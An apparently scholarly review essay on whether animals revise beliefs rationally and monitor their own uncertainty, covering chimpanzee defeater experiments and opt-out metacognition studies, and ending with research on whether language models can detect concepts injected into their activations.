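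*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, reports that chimpanzees in the first two experiments followed the rational pattern. They were significantly more likely to change their choice when the weak evidence came first (χ² = 14.03 and χ² = 20.52, each with one degree of freedom and p < .001). If the order made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. The researchers had registered their plans in advance. Fifteen chimpanzees took part, which is consistent with the group sizes of 15 to 23 that Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* gives for the five published experiments.

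These two results do not show that the chimpanzees compared the strength of the evidence. In the first experiment, an animal that always went where it had seen food, and followed sounds only when it had seen none, would do equally well. *The evolution of rationality* describes two further experiments that make such a fixed rule somewhat less plausible. In one, the chimpanzees had strong evidence for one container and weak evidence, a rattle, for another. When the experimenter took the first container away, they consistently chose the second, so they had apparently kept track of the weaker clue while they had a better one. In the other, hearing the same rattle again did not make them more likely to choose that container. They may have understood that they had learned nothing new, but they may also just have found the repeated sound less interesting.

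### The picture and the stone

In the fifth experiment, the researchers tested for undermining defeaters. In the conference abstract, this is the third experiment, with 22 chimpanzees and both a visual and an auditory version. In the visual version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In the control condition, the screen was transparent, so the original evidence was as good as before. In the auditory version, the chimpanzee chose a location because of a rattling sound, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

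The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch to the other location after seeing the picture or the stone than in the control conditions (χ² = 16.27, one degree of freedom, p < .001). The effect did not differ significantly between the two versions (χ² = 0.11, p = .743), although 22 animals is a small sample for detecting such a difference.

Niederl and Virányi say in a footnote that "essentially the same complaint" arguably extends to this study, because the new evidence overrode the old evidence by making it irrelevant, rather than merely casting doubt on it. But this differs from the Acquisition Problem, which is about animals that learn to distrust a source through repeated disappointment. Here the experimenter showed the chimpanzees what might have produced the evidence. Their reason also fits badly with their own definitions. They define an overriding defeater as evidence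 for or against some proposition, and an undermining defeater as something that changes the status of other evidence. Making a rattle irrelevant to the location of food changes the rattle's status as evidence about as completely as possible, which fits their definition of an undermining defeater.

A better objection to the visual version is that a chimpanzee that sees a picture where it thought there was an apple may conclude that no apple is there. In the control condition, nothing has replaced the apple it thought it saw, so it doesn't have that reason to leave. The chimpanzee could therefore pass the test by thinking only about where the apple is, much as I do when I find no phone on the table.

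The auditory version is harder to explain in this way. If the chimpanzees left the box because they saw something in it that wasn't food, the leaf should have had the same effect as the stone, but only the stone rattles. The chimpanzees therefore seem to have been sensitive to whether the object could account for the noise, which determines whether the noise is still evidence of food. However, they could have learned to associate stones with the absence of food, particularly if they were tested more than once, so their first choices would be the most informative.

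Knowing how often the chimpanzees switched would also help distinguish two explanations. If a chimpanzee has no evidence about the other location and loses its evidence for the first, it is back to guessing and should switch about half the time. If it takes the stone to show that the box contains no food, it should switch nearly every time. Both explanations predict more switching after a stone than after a leaf, so a significant difference between the conditions does not show which is right.

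Schleihauf and colleagues conclude from the whole series that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding reflectively to reasons means being aware of why you hold a belief. This standard goes beyond what Melis and Monsó require. A chimpanzee that thinks "the stone made that noise" has reassessed the noise, but it need not have thought about its own belief or why it held it. Engelmann (2025), another of the researchers, describes the achievement as explicitly representing the "evidential relation", the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. This is closer to what the stone test measures, but a chimpanzee might represent the causal connection between stones and noises without representing it as a relation of support.

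Whether that matters depends on what it takes to treat something as a reason. Sylvan proposes that being competently attracted to the responses a fact favours is enough, and Niederl and Virányi accept this. A chimpanzee that follows a rattle, but stops following it when a stone explains the noise, shows this kind of competence. This behaviour would not be enough for someone like Burge, who wants critical reasoners to recognise their reasons as reasons. The stone test is therefore fairly good evidence that chimpanzees have a modest kind of reflective responsiveness, but quite weak evidence that they know what they believe.

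The conference talk also covered an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees competed with a partner. Each subject chose a location, with or without evidence, and then watched the partner choose the other one. The subject could see whether the partner had evidence, but could not always see the evidence itself. Subjects changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the partner had strong evidence than in the reverse case (z = 2.02, p = .043). The result is only just significant, and the two cases differ in the subject's own evidence as well as the partner's. A chimpanzee that ignored the partner, but held on to its choice more firmly when it had evidence, would show the same difference.

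### Three species and two informants

Melis and Virányi also worked on *Nonverbal Rationality?*, which describes an experiment closer to the stricter test. Blakey and colleagues tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children with two human informants, who wore different colours and indicated which of two screens had a reward behind it. The reliable informant was always right and the unreliable one was right half the time. Both informants first indicated a screen by crouching behind it, later by kneeling between the screens and lifting a container above one of them, and finally by using only a sound. The three actions shared nothing that would help a subject who had only learned to respond to one of them. But a subject who had concluded that one informant was unreliable should have been suspicious the first time that informant used a new action.

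None of the three species distinguished between the informants. They were as willing to follow the unreliable one as the reliable one, even on the first trial with each new action, and they chose just as quickly. In a final set of tasks, in which the two informants competed for their attention, the subjects picked the reliable one 49.78% of the time. They followed both informants less as the experiment went on, and the decline was steepest in the children. Blakey and colleagues suggest that the subjects may have treated the two people as a single unreliable source, or may just have become less sure of what to do.

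This is some evidence against the generous interpretation of the earlier dog study. Dogs distinguished between informants when the pointing stayed the same but failed to do so when the form of the evidence changed, as we would expect if the earlier dogs had relied on association. However, the new task was long and complicated, and it included only eight misleading trials. The researchers also excluded 15 dogs and 14 pigs from the analysis because these animals had not followed a human's indications often enough at the beginning.

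Even adults find this kind of task surprisingly hard. In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* (2025), the same research group showed 120 people videos of a reliable and an unreliable informant. Participants who got explicit negative feedback after a wrong choice, and learned where the reward had been, began to distinguish the informants after two or three misleading trials, but those who only saw that no reward appeared did not. Adults can certainly judge that someone is unreliable, so failing a test like this does not show that an agent lacks that ability. The dogs, pigs and toddlers had somewhat better feedback than the second group of adults, because the experimenters tried to let them see the reward being removed from behind the other screen.

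*Reflective belief revision before the age of reason* (Blakey, Dow and colleagues, 2026) tested 93 children aged three to six. Older children and those with better language were more likely to follow the reliable informant over the unreliable one. But neither age nor language predicted which informant the children preferred when the two competed in a new context, which is closer to what the stricter test demands. If reflection depended mainly on language, we might expect language to predict that preference too.

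Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, argue that rationality begins with what subjects do without reflecting. On this view, an animal or a child could come to see a source as unreliable by generalising from many separate disappointments. But if so, as Blakey and colleagues acknowledge, it will presumably always be possible in principle to explain the subject's behaviour by those disappointments. This would make the view hard to test by the method that suits it best.

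### An opaque tunnel

Niederl and Virányi try to avoid this difficulty by designing tests in which the animal has not experienced any relevant disappointments. One option is to imitate testimony. If you tell me that Amy's weather forecasts are unreliable, I can distrust them even if they have never misled me. An animal can't be told this, but it might form an opinion of an informant by watching how others respond to it.

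They think a second option is more promising. It involves higher-order reasons, which are facts that change how strongly other facts count for or against a response. An undermining defeater is one example, but there are practical ones too. Suppose an animal can reach food through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. A tunnel's opacity is normally no reason to take it or avoid it, but it becomes a reason to take it if a competitor is watching.

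The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor in three separate phases, so that it never experienced the combination before the test. The researchers would then look at its first choice. If the animal was indifferent between the tunnels when alone but chose the opaque one when a competitor was watching, associations from the training phases could not easily explain the difference.

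This would avoid the Acquisition Problem, but a positive result would still be ambiguous. The animal might simply want to reach the food unseen and realise that the opaque tunnel would let it do so. Niederl and Virányi would say that it had responded to a change in what the tunnel's opacity favours. Alvarez could say that it had responded to one complicated fact, that the tunnel hides it from the competitor. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, but Alvarez's does not require the animal to think about reasons. The test also concerns reasons for action, so success would not directly show that the animal can assess evidence for a belief.

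Other experiments suggest that some animals might well pass. In a study by Karg and colleagues (2015), chimpanzees preferred to steal food from a container whose lid they had experienced as opaque, rather than from one with an identical-looking lid that they knew was see-through. In *Canine perspective taking* (Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues, 2025), dogs chose between two plates of forbidden food, only one of which had been in a human's line of sight when the dogs explored the room. During the test the dogs could hear signs of the human but not see her, and they stole from the plate where she could not have seen them. The dogs had information about sight lines beforehand, and the study was not about higher-order reasons, but it shows that dogs take hiding into account even when nobody is in view.

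Ariane Veit and Niederl have worked out the tunnel design for dogs in an unpublished manuscript. In late November 2026, the University of Stirling's list of publications from Melis's project on rationality and defeaters included no results from it.

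## Testing whether animals monitor their own uncertainty

A chimpanzee that stops trusting a rattle after seeing a stone may be thinking only about the stone and the rattle. Other experiments try to find out whether animals keep track of how sure they are. They usually let the animal act on its doubts, for example by skipping a test, looking for more information or exchanging a guess for a smaller reward. Researchers call these experiments tests of metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes, but disagree about whether metacognition requires thoughts about those processes.

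### When it pays to decline

In an opt-out task, an animal can either take a test or decline it. Suppose it gets 1 unit of food for a right answer, nothing for a wrong answer and 0.6 units for declining. If its chance of being right is p, taking the test earns it p units on average, so it should decline whenever p is below 0.6.

Suppose that a monkey has to remember which of two pictures it saw a minute ago. Half the time it remembers and answers correctly. The rest of the time it has forgotten and has to guess, and half its guesses are right. If it takes every test, it gets 75% of them right and earns 0.75 per trial. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it earns 1 on half the trials and 0.6 for declining the other half, which averages 0.8. It also answers correctly on every test it chooses to take, but on only 75% of the tests it is forced to take. Researchers look for this gap in accuracy,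 and for whether the animal declines more often when tests are harder.

The monkey couldn't do this by following a rule based only on the delay. After a one-minute delay, its overall chance of being right is 75%, so under such a rule it would take every test. To earn more, it has to be sensitive to something that differs between trials when it remembers and trials when it has forgotten. It might represent how confident it is.

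In other tasks, an animal can do just as well by learning a rule about the stimuli. Suppose a rat has to classify sounds as short or long, and often misclassifies those in between. It could learn to sort sounds into short, medium and long, and to decline the test after medium ones. Because its hearing is imprecise, the same sound will seem long on some trials and medium on others. When the sound seems long, the rat takes the test and is usually right. When it seems medium, the rat declines if it can and guesses if it can't. It will therefore do better on chosen tests than on forced ones, even for sounds of the same length, without representing its confidence. *metacognition in the rat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to a well-known experiment on rats.

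### Monkeys and rats that opt out

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment on rhesus monkeys became the model for much later work. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes the procedure. A monkey studied a clip-art image on a touchscreen and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. Picking the studied image earned a preferred food, and picking another image earned nothing. Declining the test always earned a less preferred food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. Monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten, and they were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, particularly when the tests were difficult.

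The monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw the test images, so they could not have been reacting to how hard a particular test looked. They also declined more often when the experimenter had shown them no image to remember. Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020), in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*, think this strengthens the case that monkeys monitor whether they have a memory. However, a monkey could also decline because it noticed that no image had appeared, without monitoring its memory.

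Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, adapted Hampton's design. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. Noises of up to 3.62 seconds counted as short, and those of at least 4.42 seconds as long. The rat then poked its nose into one of two lit holes to take or decline a test. Pressing the correct lever in the test earned six pellets, pressing the wrong one earned none, and declining the test earned three. The three rats whose results Crystal presents declined difficult tests more often than easy ones, and their accuracy dropped more on difficult tests when they had to take the test than when they could decline it.

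With these rewards, a rat that guesses gets six pellets half the time, an average of three, which is the same as it gets for declining. So the rats couldn't have got more food on average by declining, even when they had no idea of the answer. They may have just preferred a certain reward to a gamble. That preference would fit with their being uncertain, but it makes their behaviour harder to interpret as a good strategy for getting food.

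Crystal himself came to doubt that the experiment shows metacognition, because of a model that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 2008. In the model, each sound produces a tendency to press the "short" lever, which is strongest for the shortest sounds, and a tendency to press the "long" lever, which is strongest for the longest. Each sound also produces a weak tendency to decline, which is the same across the range. The simulated animal acts on whichever tendency is strongest. It declines mostly in the middle of the range, where the tendencies to press either lever are weak, and it does better on chosen tests than on forced ones. A similar model in which memories fade with time reproduces the results from Hampton's monkeys, including those from trials with no image.

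This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the two patterns as proof of metacognition, but the model may still contain something like metacognition. In the memory version, the animal declines when its memory is too weak to outweigh a fixed threshold. Someone with a liberal view of metacognition could call this a simple way of monitoring a memory. Someone stricter would reply that the threshold just outweighs the memory, and nothing in the animal represents the memory as weak.

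### Ruling out simpler explanations

Disrupting the feedback makes learned rules a less plausible explanation. In a 2006 experiment that Englund and Beran describe, monkeys classified boxes of pixels as dense or sparse, and received their rewards and penalties only at the end of a block of trials, in a scrambled order. They could hardly have learned which stimuli led to penalties, yet they still opted out selectively. They sometimes opted out of densities they were good at classifying, as if they were relying on how hard the task seemed rather than on their record of success. Crystal argues that the 2008 model can explain such results too, because its tendency to decline doesn't depend on having learned anything about particular stimuli.

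Another worry is response competition, in which an animal might decline a test simply because no answer attracts it strongly. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, explain that researchers can avoid this by having the animal express its confidence before it sees the test or after it has answered. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys expressed their confidence after answering. The monkeys saw six pictures, tried to pick out one of them from a set of nine, and then placed a bet. A "high confidence" bet earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a "low confidence" bet always earned a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

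Chimpanzees do something similar without learning symbols for confidence. Englund and Beran report a computerised task in which the reward for a correct answer arrived at a dispenser some distance away, and was lost if the chimpanzee didn't get there in time. The chimpanzees were more likely to set off before the computer gave feedback when they had answered correctly.

Monkeys can also apply these skills to unfamiliar problems to some extent. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys that had learned to decline other tests had to judge which of two events had come first, and they could decline this new test on two-thirds of the trials. Hampton and colleagues report that the monkeys accepted more tests when the events were further apart in time, which made the order easier to remember.

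After reviewing this work, Subias and colleagues conclude that there is now a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Crystal had warned in 2019 that declaring a consensus would not resolve the dispute, and that researchers need precise models of metacognition to compare with the simpler ones. The evidence is much weaker for pigeons and dogs, and mixed for capuchin monkeys and rats. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often when a task required information they could get only that way. But *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* reports a pilot study in which none of the four rats showed that behavior.

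### Looking before choosing

Great apes have often done well on a task that Call and Carpenter introduced in 2001. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view and sometimes behind a barrier. The ape can bend down and look into the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. An ape could do this by following a simple rule, such as "reach for food if you have seen it, and otherwise search until you do". But apes also look less when they have heard the food rattle in a particular tube, and when looking takes more effort, they mainly cut unnecessary looks.

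In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018) made looking take more effort. Three chimpanzees could use a piece of pipe to lift the lids of five containers, one of which held a marshmallow. When the experimenters gave them the pipe, they checked even if they had just seen where the marshmallow was. The experimenters then made them choose between taking the pipe and pointing to a container straight away. After some practice, all three took the pipe significantly more often when they had been shown an empty container than when they had been shown the food. In a later experiment with several kinds of food, they also used the pipe when they had seen a less preferred food but didn't know where the best one was, which a rule of pointing wherever they had seen food would not explain.

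In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) studied how apes respond to evidence against an opinion they already hold. They tested 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds. Each participant looked through the windows of two boxes and chose the one that seemed to hold the larger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second window in each. On some trials, lenses made the other reward look larger through the second window. Participants could peek in from the top before making a final choice.

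Overall, participants peeked more when the two views conflicted (χ² = 16.10, p < .0001). The effect seemed to come from the apes and the five-year-olds, since the three-year-olds peeked slightly more when the views agreed. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone does not show that apes outperform three-year-olds.

O'Madagain and colleagues think the participants were examining the reasons for their beliefs. The participants may instead have forgotten the first view and simply found the second one puzzling. But when the views conflicted, they were more likely to peek first into the box that the new view counted against (z = 7.93, p < .0001), which suggests that the first view still influenced them. A participant that always began with the box it had originally chosen would show the same pattern, though. It would have to remember its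 choice, and something about the conflict would have to make it peek, but it might be wondering which grape is bigger rather than whether its belief is well founded.

In a second study, the conflict came from a partner who chose the box the participant believed was empty. Children of both ages tended to check again. The apes didn't, even though they followed their partner's choices 63% of the time when they had no information of their own. An animal can therefore be sensitive to one kind of conflicting evidence and almost indifferent to another.

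### Half a grape for certain

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) describes an experiment in which nine chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo could abandon a guess. An experimenter put a whole grape under one of two cups, either in view or behind a screen. After the chimpanzee picked a cup, the experimenter replaced the other cup with half a grape and let it choose again.

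A chimpanzee that saw the grape go under its cup should keep the cup rather than take the half grape. One that guessed has an even chance of a whole grape, which is worth half a grape on average, so either choice is reasonable. On average, the chimpanzees took the half grape on 11% of trials when they had seen the grape hidden and 53% when they had not, and every one took it more often when it had not. They differed greatly in how willing they were to gamble. Lucy took the half grape after 8% of her guesses, while Louis took it after 92% of his and on 58% of the trials on which he had seen the grape hidden.

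The chimpanzees might have been reacting to the screen, or might have had only a faint idea of a grape they hadn't seen under a cup. So in a second experiment, the experimenter always used the screen and hid the grape under either a single cup or one of two. The ten chimpanzees took the half grape on about 10% of trials with one cup and 37% with two, although three showed no difference.

The chimpanzees could also take new evidence into account. In the last experiment, they saw what was under the cup they had not chosen. They took the half grape on 71% of trials when that cup held the whole grape, and on 13% when it was empty.

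These results count against the hypothesis that apes imagine one possible location for the food and treat it as a fact. An ape that did so would be as confident after a guess as after seeing the grape. Jones and Call also conclude that chimpanzees are aware of their own uncertainty. But a chimpanzee might think that the grape could be under either cup, and act accordingly, without thinking about its own state of mind.

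### Risk, feelings and self-monitoring

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, interpret most of this research in that way. They don't think the animals are just following learned associations. On their view, a monkey facing a hard test imagines taking it, expects to get no food, and prefers the option with the better prospects. The monkey's uncertainty affects what it does, but it is thinking about the test and the food rather than about its uncertainty. Similarly, a curious ape has a question in mind, such as where the food is, which prompts it to look. It doesn't also have to think that it lacks knowledge.

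One of Carruthers and Williams's arguments concerns capuchins, which rarely used an opt-out response when a guess had a 50% chance of success. When the researchers gave them six options instead of two, so that a guess would succeed less than 20% of the time, the capuchins began to opt out when they should. Carruthers and Williams infer that capuchins are less sensitive to risk than macaques. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that opting out involves only an assessment of risk. An animal that monitored its own confidence would still need to decide how much confidence was enough, and that decision would also depend on the odds and on how much the animal minds losing.

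A study of humans by Nicholson and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave people an opt-out task like the ones used with monkeys and also asked how confident they were in their answers. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as others on the opt-out task but worse on the confidence judgements, which Carruthers and Williams think depend on the same abilities as understanding other people's minds. They conclude that the opt-out task probably isn't metacognitive. They acknowledge that there could instead be two separate kinds of metacognition, but see little reason to believe it.

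Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that there are two kinds of metacognition. Conceptual metacognition relies on beliefs about oneself and the task, such as the belief that one is bad at remembering names. Procedural metacognition relies on feelings, such as the feeling someone may have while trying to remember a name that it is about to come to her, or that it won't. These feelings seem to depend on signs of how the search is going, such as how long it takes and how many alternatives come to mind. The brain gradually learns which signs go with success. A monkey could be guided by such feelings without having any concept of memory or knowledge.

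Proust cites research in which children of about three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, then rated their confidence on a scale of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they had remembered than for those they hadn't, but they looked at the most confident faces for longer when they had answered correctly. Monkeys also make mistakes that fit Proust's account. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, mentions an experiment in which monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images, although contrast made no difference to their accuracy. A monkey that had only learned which images led to rewards would have no reason to be more confident about these images, but they may be easier to take in and so produce a stronger feeling of confidence.

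Proust and Carruthers therefore agree that an animal can act on its uncertainty without thinking about it as a mental state. Much of their disagreement is about whether to call that metacognition. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers recommends studying the control of thought and the representation of thought separately. But there is also a substantive question about what the feeling of uncertainty represents. It may represent the test as risky, or it may represent a memory as poor, in which case it is about the monkey's own mind even if the monkey has no concept of memory. The experiments have trouble distinguishing these possibilities because the tests that are risky for a monkey are usually the ones for which its memory is poor.

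Others think that at least some animals monitor themselves. Hampton argues that monkeys sometimes use private signals, which no outside observer could detect, and he is willing to call this introspection. He adds that giving monkeys a second task at the same time harms their judgements of uncertainty more than it harms their answers, so the two seem to involve different processes. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello (2022) also holds that apes monitor their own thinking, and proposes that this ability is closely connected to their ability to understand others.

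Subias and colleagues describe studies in which monkeys with impairments in part of the prefrontal cortex misjudged their own memory or perception, acting as if they lacked information they had. This is good evidence that having a memory and acting on how good it is depend on partly different mechanisms. But Carruthers and Williams can point out that one process can monitor another's output without representing the other process itself. For example, attention picks out an important sound by responding to the sound, without representing the hearing of it.

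### Acting well under uncertainty

On Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition, these animals introspect only if they represent their uncertainty in some way, and Carruthers denies that they do. Stoljar's definition is harder to meet because it requires the uncertainty to be conscious, which none of these experiments shows.

The animals' behaviour can be rational even if they do not introspect. In another experiment that Englund and Beran describe, monkeys earned a token for each correct classification but lost all their tokens after a mistake. They could cash in their tokens for food at any time. Suppose a monkey has n tokens and would cash them in after one more answer. It can have n now, or it can answer and have n + 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. It should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above n/(n + 1), which is 50% with one token and 80% with four.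 The monkeys did become more cautious as their tokens accumulated, cashing in when faced with a wider range of difficult stimuli.

These monkeys adjusted to both the difficulty of the test and what they stood to lose. A monkey has a good reason to stop if it would probably get the next answer wrong, and the monkeys seem to have been sensitive to such reasons, though not perfectly. They did not need to think of them as reasons, so this is unreflective responsiveness. It is a rational achievement that many people with good introspection fail to match when they gamble.

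## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

Monkeys can reveal their uncertainty only through their behavior, while language models can also describe their internal states in words. These descriptions prove very little, because models can produce them by imitating the human writing in their training data. For this reason, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports."

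A language model may make a true statement about itself without detecting any internal state. As Lindsey points out, a model might say that it is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, just because it was trained to say so. A model can also be trained to deny having thoughts, so its denials are no more informative.

Researchers therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a model's reports about itself. They change something inside the model and see whether its answers change, ask it for facts about itself that an outsider could not infer, or let it decline questions and see whether it declines the ones it would probably get wrong.

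### Planting a concept

Lindsey tried concept injection with nine versions of Claude, the family of models made by the company Anthropic. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", the researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it starts to answer.
2. The researcher subtracts the model's average activations for the same prompt with other words. The remaining vector should represent bread in particular.
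3. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that some trials will include an injected "thought", and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model reads the question and answers it, the researcher adds the vector to its activations at the same layer. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.

The layer passes on h + αv instead of its usual vector h, where v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't use it to detect one.

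A second model judged the answers and counted a trial as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the experiment, succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials.

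These rules reflect Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness. Naming the right concept shows accuracy, and the comparison with control trials tests grounding, or whether the report depends on the state it describes. The third criterion, internality, rules out reports based on the model's own output, so Claude had to report the thought before mentioning the concept. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires more than an impulse to say "bread". Lindsey argues that this impulse alone would not lead to the answer "yes", so something in the model must first have registered it. This evidence is indirect, as Lindsey acknowledges, because a much simpler mechanism might connect unusual activations to the word "yes".

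In one failed trial, the injected concept clearly influenced the answer without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Stronger injections often made the model ramble about the concept or write nonsense. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Even in the successful trials, nobody can check the details that Claude added, such as its claim that a thought felt "overly intense".

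Another of Lindsey's experiments was closer to something a model might need to do in practice. Lindsey wrote an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if it were the model's own answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to say it had meant the word, even though it had never chosen it. The model seems to have used its earlier activations, not just the text, to judge whether the answer was its own.

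### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

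If the models detected injections by recognising the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be fairly close, such as "music" for "trumpets". But 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Correct guesses came later in the answer than wrong ones, and Qwen made far fewer correct guesses when the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. This suggests that the models often name the right concept because the injection pushes them to talk about it.

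Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's "Ok" reply to the instructions in the transcript with the concept word, such as "Bread". This helped the models name injected concepts much more than it helped them detect injections. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is. If so, Lindsey's 20% success rate partly measures something other than introspection, because the correct names may come from the injection's effect on the model's words.

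*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some reason to think that models can detect something about the content of an injected concept. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The text was identical with or without the injection, but the model's responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection might have a lingering effect that makes the concept word more likely without the model detecting anything. *Latent Introspection* leaves open whether anomaly detection explains some of its results.

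### Saying "yes" to everything

An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this in *Detecting the Disturbance*, which tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. A strong injection in the first layer raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's apparent 97% accuracy at detecting injections was therefore not evidence that it detected them.

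This explanation works less well for larger models. Lindsey tried the same injections with unrelated questions and found that Opus 4.1 was no more likely to answer "yes". Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias in their models, but they did find a bias towards "yes" on questions that resembled the one about injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. In one of the more favourable settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than any of these, at a raw rate of 53.9%, so it does seem to detect some of them, but that rate probably overstates how often.

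A better solution is to ask questions that can't be answered with "yes." Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify the sentence. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). The model succeeded only when they injected the concept into an early layer.

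Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, combined the two kinds of test. They gave a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers looked only at the scores for the first token of the answer, so the model could not get any help from what it had written. They used digits, letters and number words as labels, both in order and shuffled. The results, averaged over the six sets of labels, with the lowest and highest in brackets, were:

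| Model | Chose the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

All three models did much better than the 10% expected from guessing among the ten words. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just responding to the size of the change. However, the researchers selected concepts that the models had already been good at locating, so accuracy would be lower for an arbitrary concept. The results also depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama chose one of the words on 87% of the trials with no injection, so its choices in that setting are poor evidence that it could tell whether anything had happened.

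Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published its weights from many stages of training. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the model's later activations. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even when the network was untrained and its weights were random. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. After pretraining and some further training on text, the model reached 89.6%.

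So an injection leaves an obvious trace, and training may only have to teach the model to recognize it. The model would still be detecting a change in its own activations, but this gives us little reason to expect that it could detect something subtler, such as which consideration led it to a particular answer.

### How a model gets from the injection to its answer

Zou and colleagues also looked for the parts of the models that produce these answers. They concentrated on attention heads, which let a model use its processing of earlier tokens when it processes a later one. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% or 4% of the total, mainly affected whether the model reported an injection at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position.

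To test this, the researchers replaced the output of particular heads with their output from another trial. When the gate heads' output came from a trial with an injection at one word and the router heads' output came from a trial with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' trial. When the researchers set the gate heads' output to what it would have been without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still had information about the position. This fits quite well with Lederman and Mahowald's view that knowing that something has happened is separate from knowing what it was.

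*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another two-stage process, in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model has "gate" features that make it answer "no" by default. When researchers inject a concept, features in earlier layers respond and suppress the gates, so the model becomes more likely to say "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these affect many of the same gates.

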